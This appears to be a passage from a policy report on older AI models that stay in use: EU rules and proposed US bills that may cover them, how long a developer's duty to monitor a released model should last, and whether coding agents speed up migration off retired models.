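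Some rules do apply to older systems. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned the use of AI systems of any age to make child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Providers of older systems that generate text, images, audio or video had until that day to comply with the rule on marking their output as artificial. It is less clear what a developer must do about image-model weights it released years ago. The amending regulation calls for corrective measures that are reasonable given how the developer distributed the system, and gives open-source releases as an example.

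### Proposals in the United States

In early December 2026, Congress was considering three main bills on frontier AI. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to run evaluations and give it the power to block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The FRONTIER Act was the least prescriptive, and the SAFE AI Act was still a discussion draft.

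It is unclear whether any of the proposed laws would cover models released before it took effect. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, included incident reporting and ongoing assessments, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Duties like these could apply to a model already in use. A government with the power to block models could also make a company stop serving an old hosted one, but it could not recall weights that people have downloaded.

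### How long a developer's duty should last

A provider's duty to monitor and fix a hosted model can last as long as the provider serves it. An open-weight model has no such end point. The table shows how much of the copies' running time up to age 30 would fall within the developer's duty. It assumes copies that are one year old and have an even chance of lasting another year, under the Lindy and exponential curves used earlier.

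| Duty ends | Covered, Lindy | Covered, exponential |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years after release | 32% | 75% |
| 5 years after release | 47% | 94% |
| 10 years after release | 68% | nearly 100% |
| When 5% of the copies remain | 88% (at age 20) | 95% (at age 5.3) |

A duty with a five-year term is nearly enough under the exponential curve but misses more than half the running time under the Lindy curve. A duty tied to use covers most of the running time under either curve, so a regulator wouldn't need to know which one is right.

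Making the duty depend on how much a model is used also causes problems. Nobody can count private copies, and automated tests inflate download figures. A developer could lower a model's measured use by deleting its page, even if re-uploaded copies kept spreading. The duty could also last unreasonably long. If a model had a million copies at age one and the duty lasted until 10,000 remained, the duty would end when the model was between seven and eight years old under the exponential curve, but 100 years old under the Lindy curve.

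A reasonable compromise would be for the duty to last a fixed minimum of a few years. A regulator could then extend it a year at a time, up to a maximum, while independent estimates of the model's use stayed above a threshold. The length could also depend on how much work the duty requires. Publishing a warning about an eight-year-old model takes little work, but a small developer may be unable to train a corrected version.

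Long support can also keep old versions in use, as it did with Windows. Requiring developers to keep repairing an old model would reduce the harm per copy but might increase the number of copies. Requiring them to warn users and direct them to a safer successor would be less likely to increase that number.

### Whether coding agents will shorten the tail

Coding agents, which can edit and test software with little supervision, make migration easier. An AI assistant is already listed as co-author on 43 percent of the code changes that Kim matched to a retirement. Most migrations were still late, probably because the main obstacle was noticing the retirement rather than writing the code.

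Agents could help more if they looked for old models without being asked. Kim suggests an automatic check that compares the model names in a program with providers' retirement lists and raises an error before the shutdown date. An agent could run that check, replace the old model and test the result. This would save the most work on fine-tuned applications.

But an agent can only update software that somebody has asked it to maintain. Suppose half of a model's deployments have attentive owners, who replace the model at a rate of 10 percent a month, and the other half are neglected and end at a rate of 2 percent a month. The average deployment lasts 30 months. If agents tripled the replacement rate among attentive owners, the average would fall only to about 27 months, and neglected deployments would account for 94 percent of all running time, up from 83 percent. The hazard would also fall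 more steeply with age, because deployments with attentive owners would end sooner.
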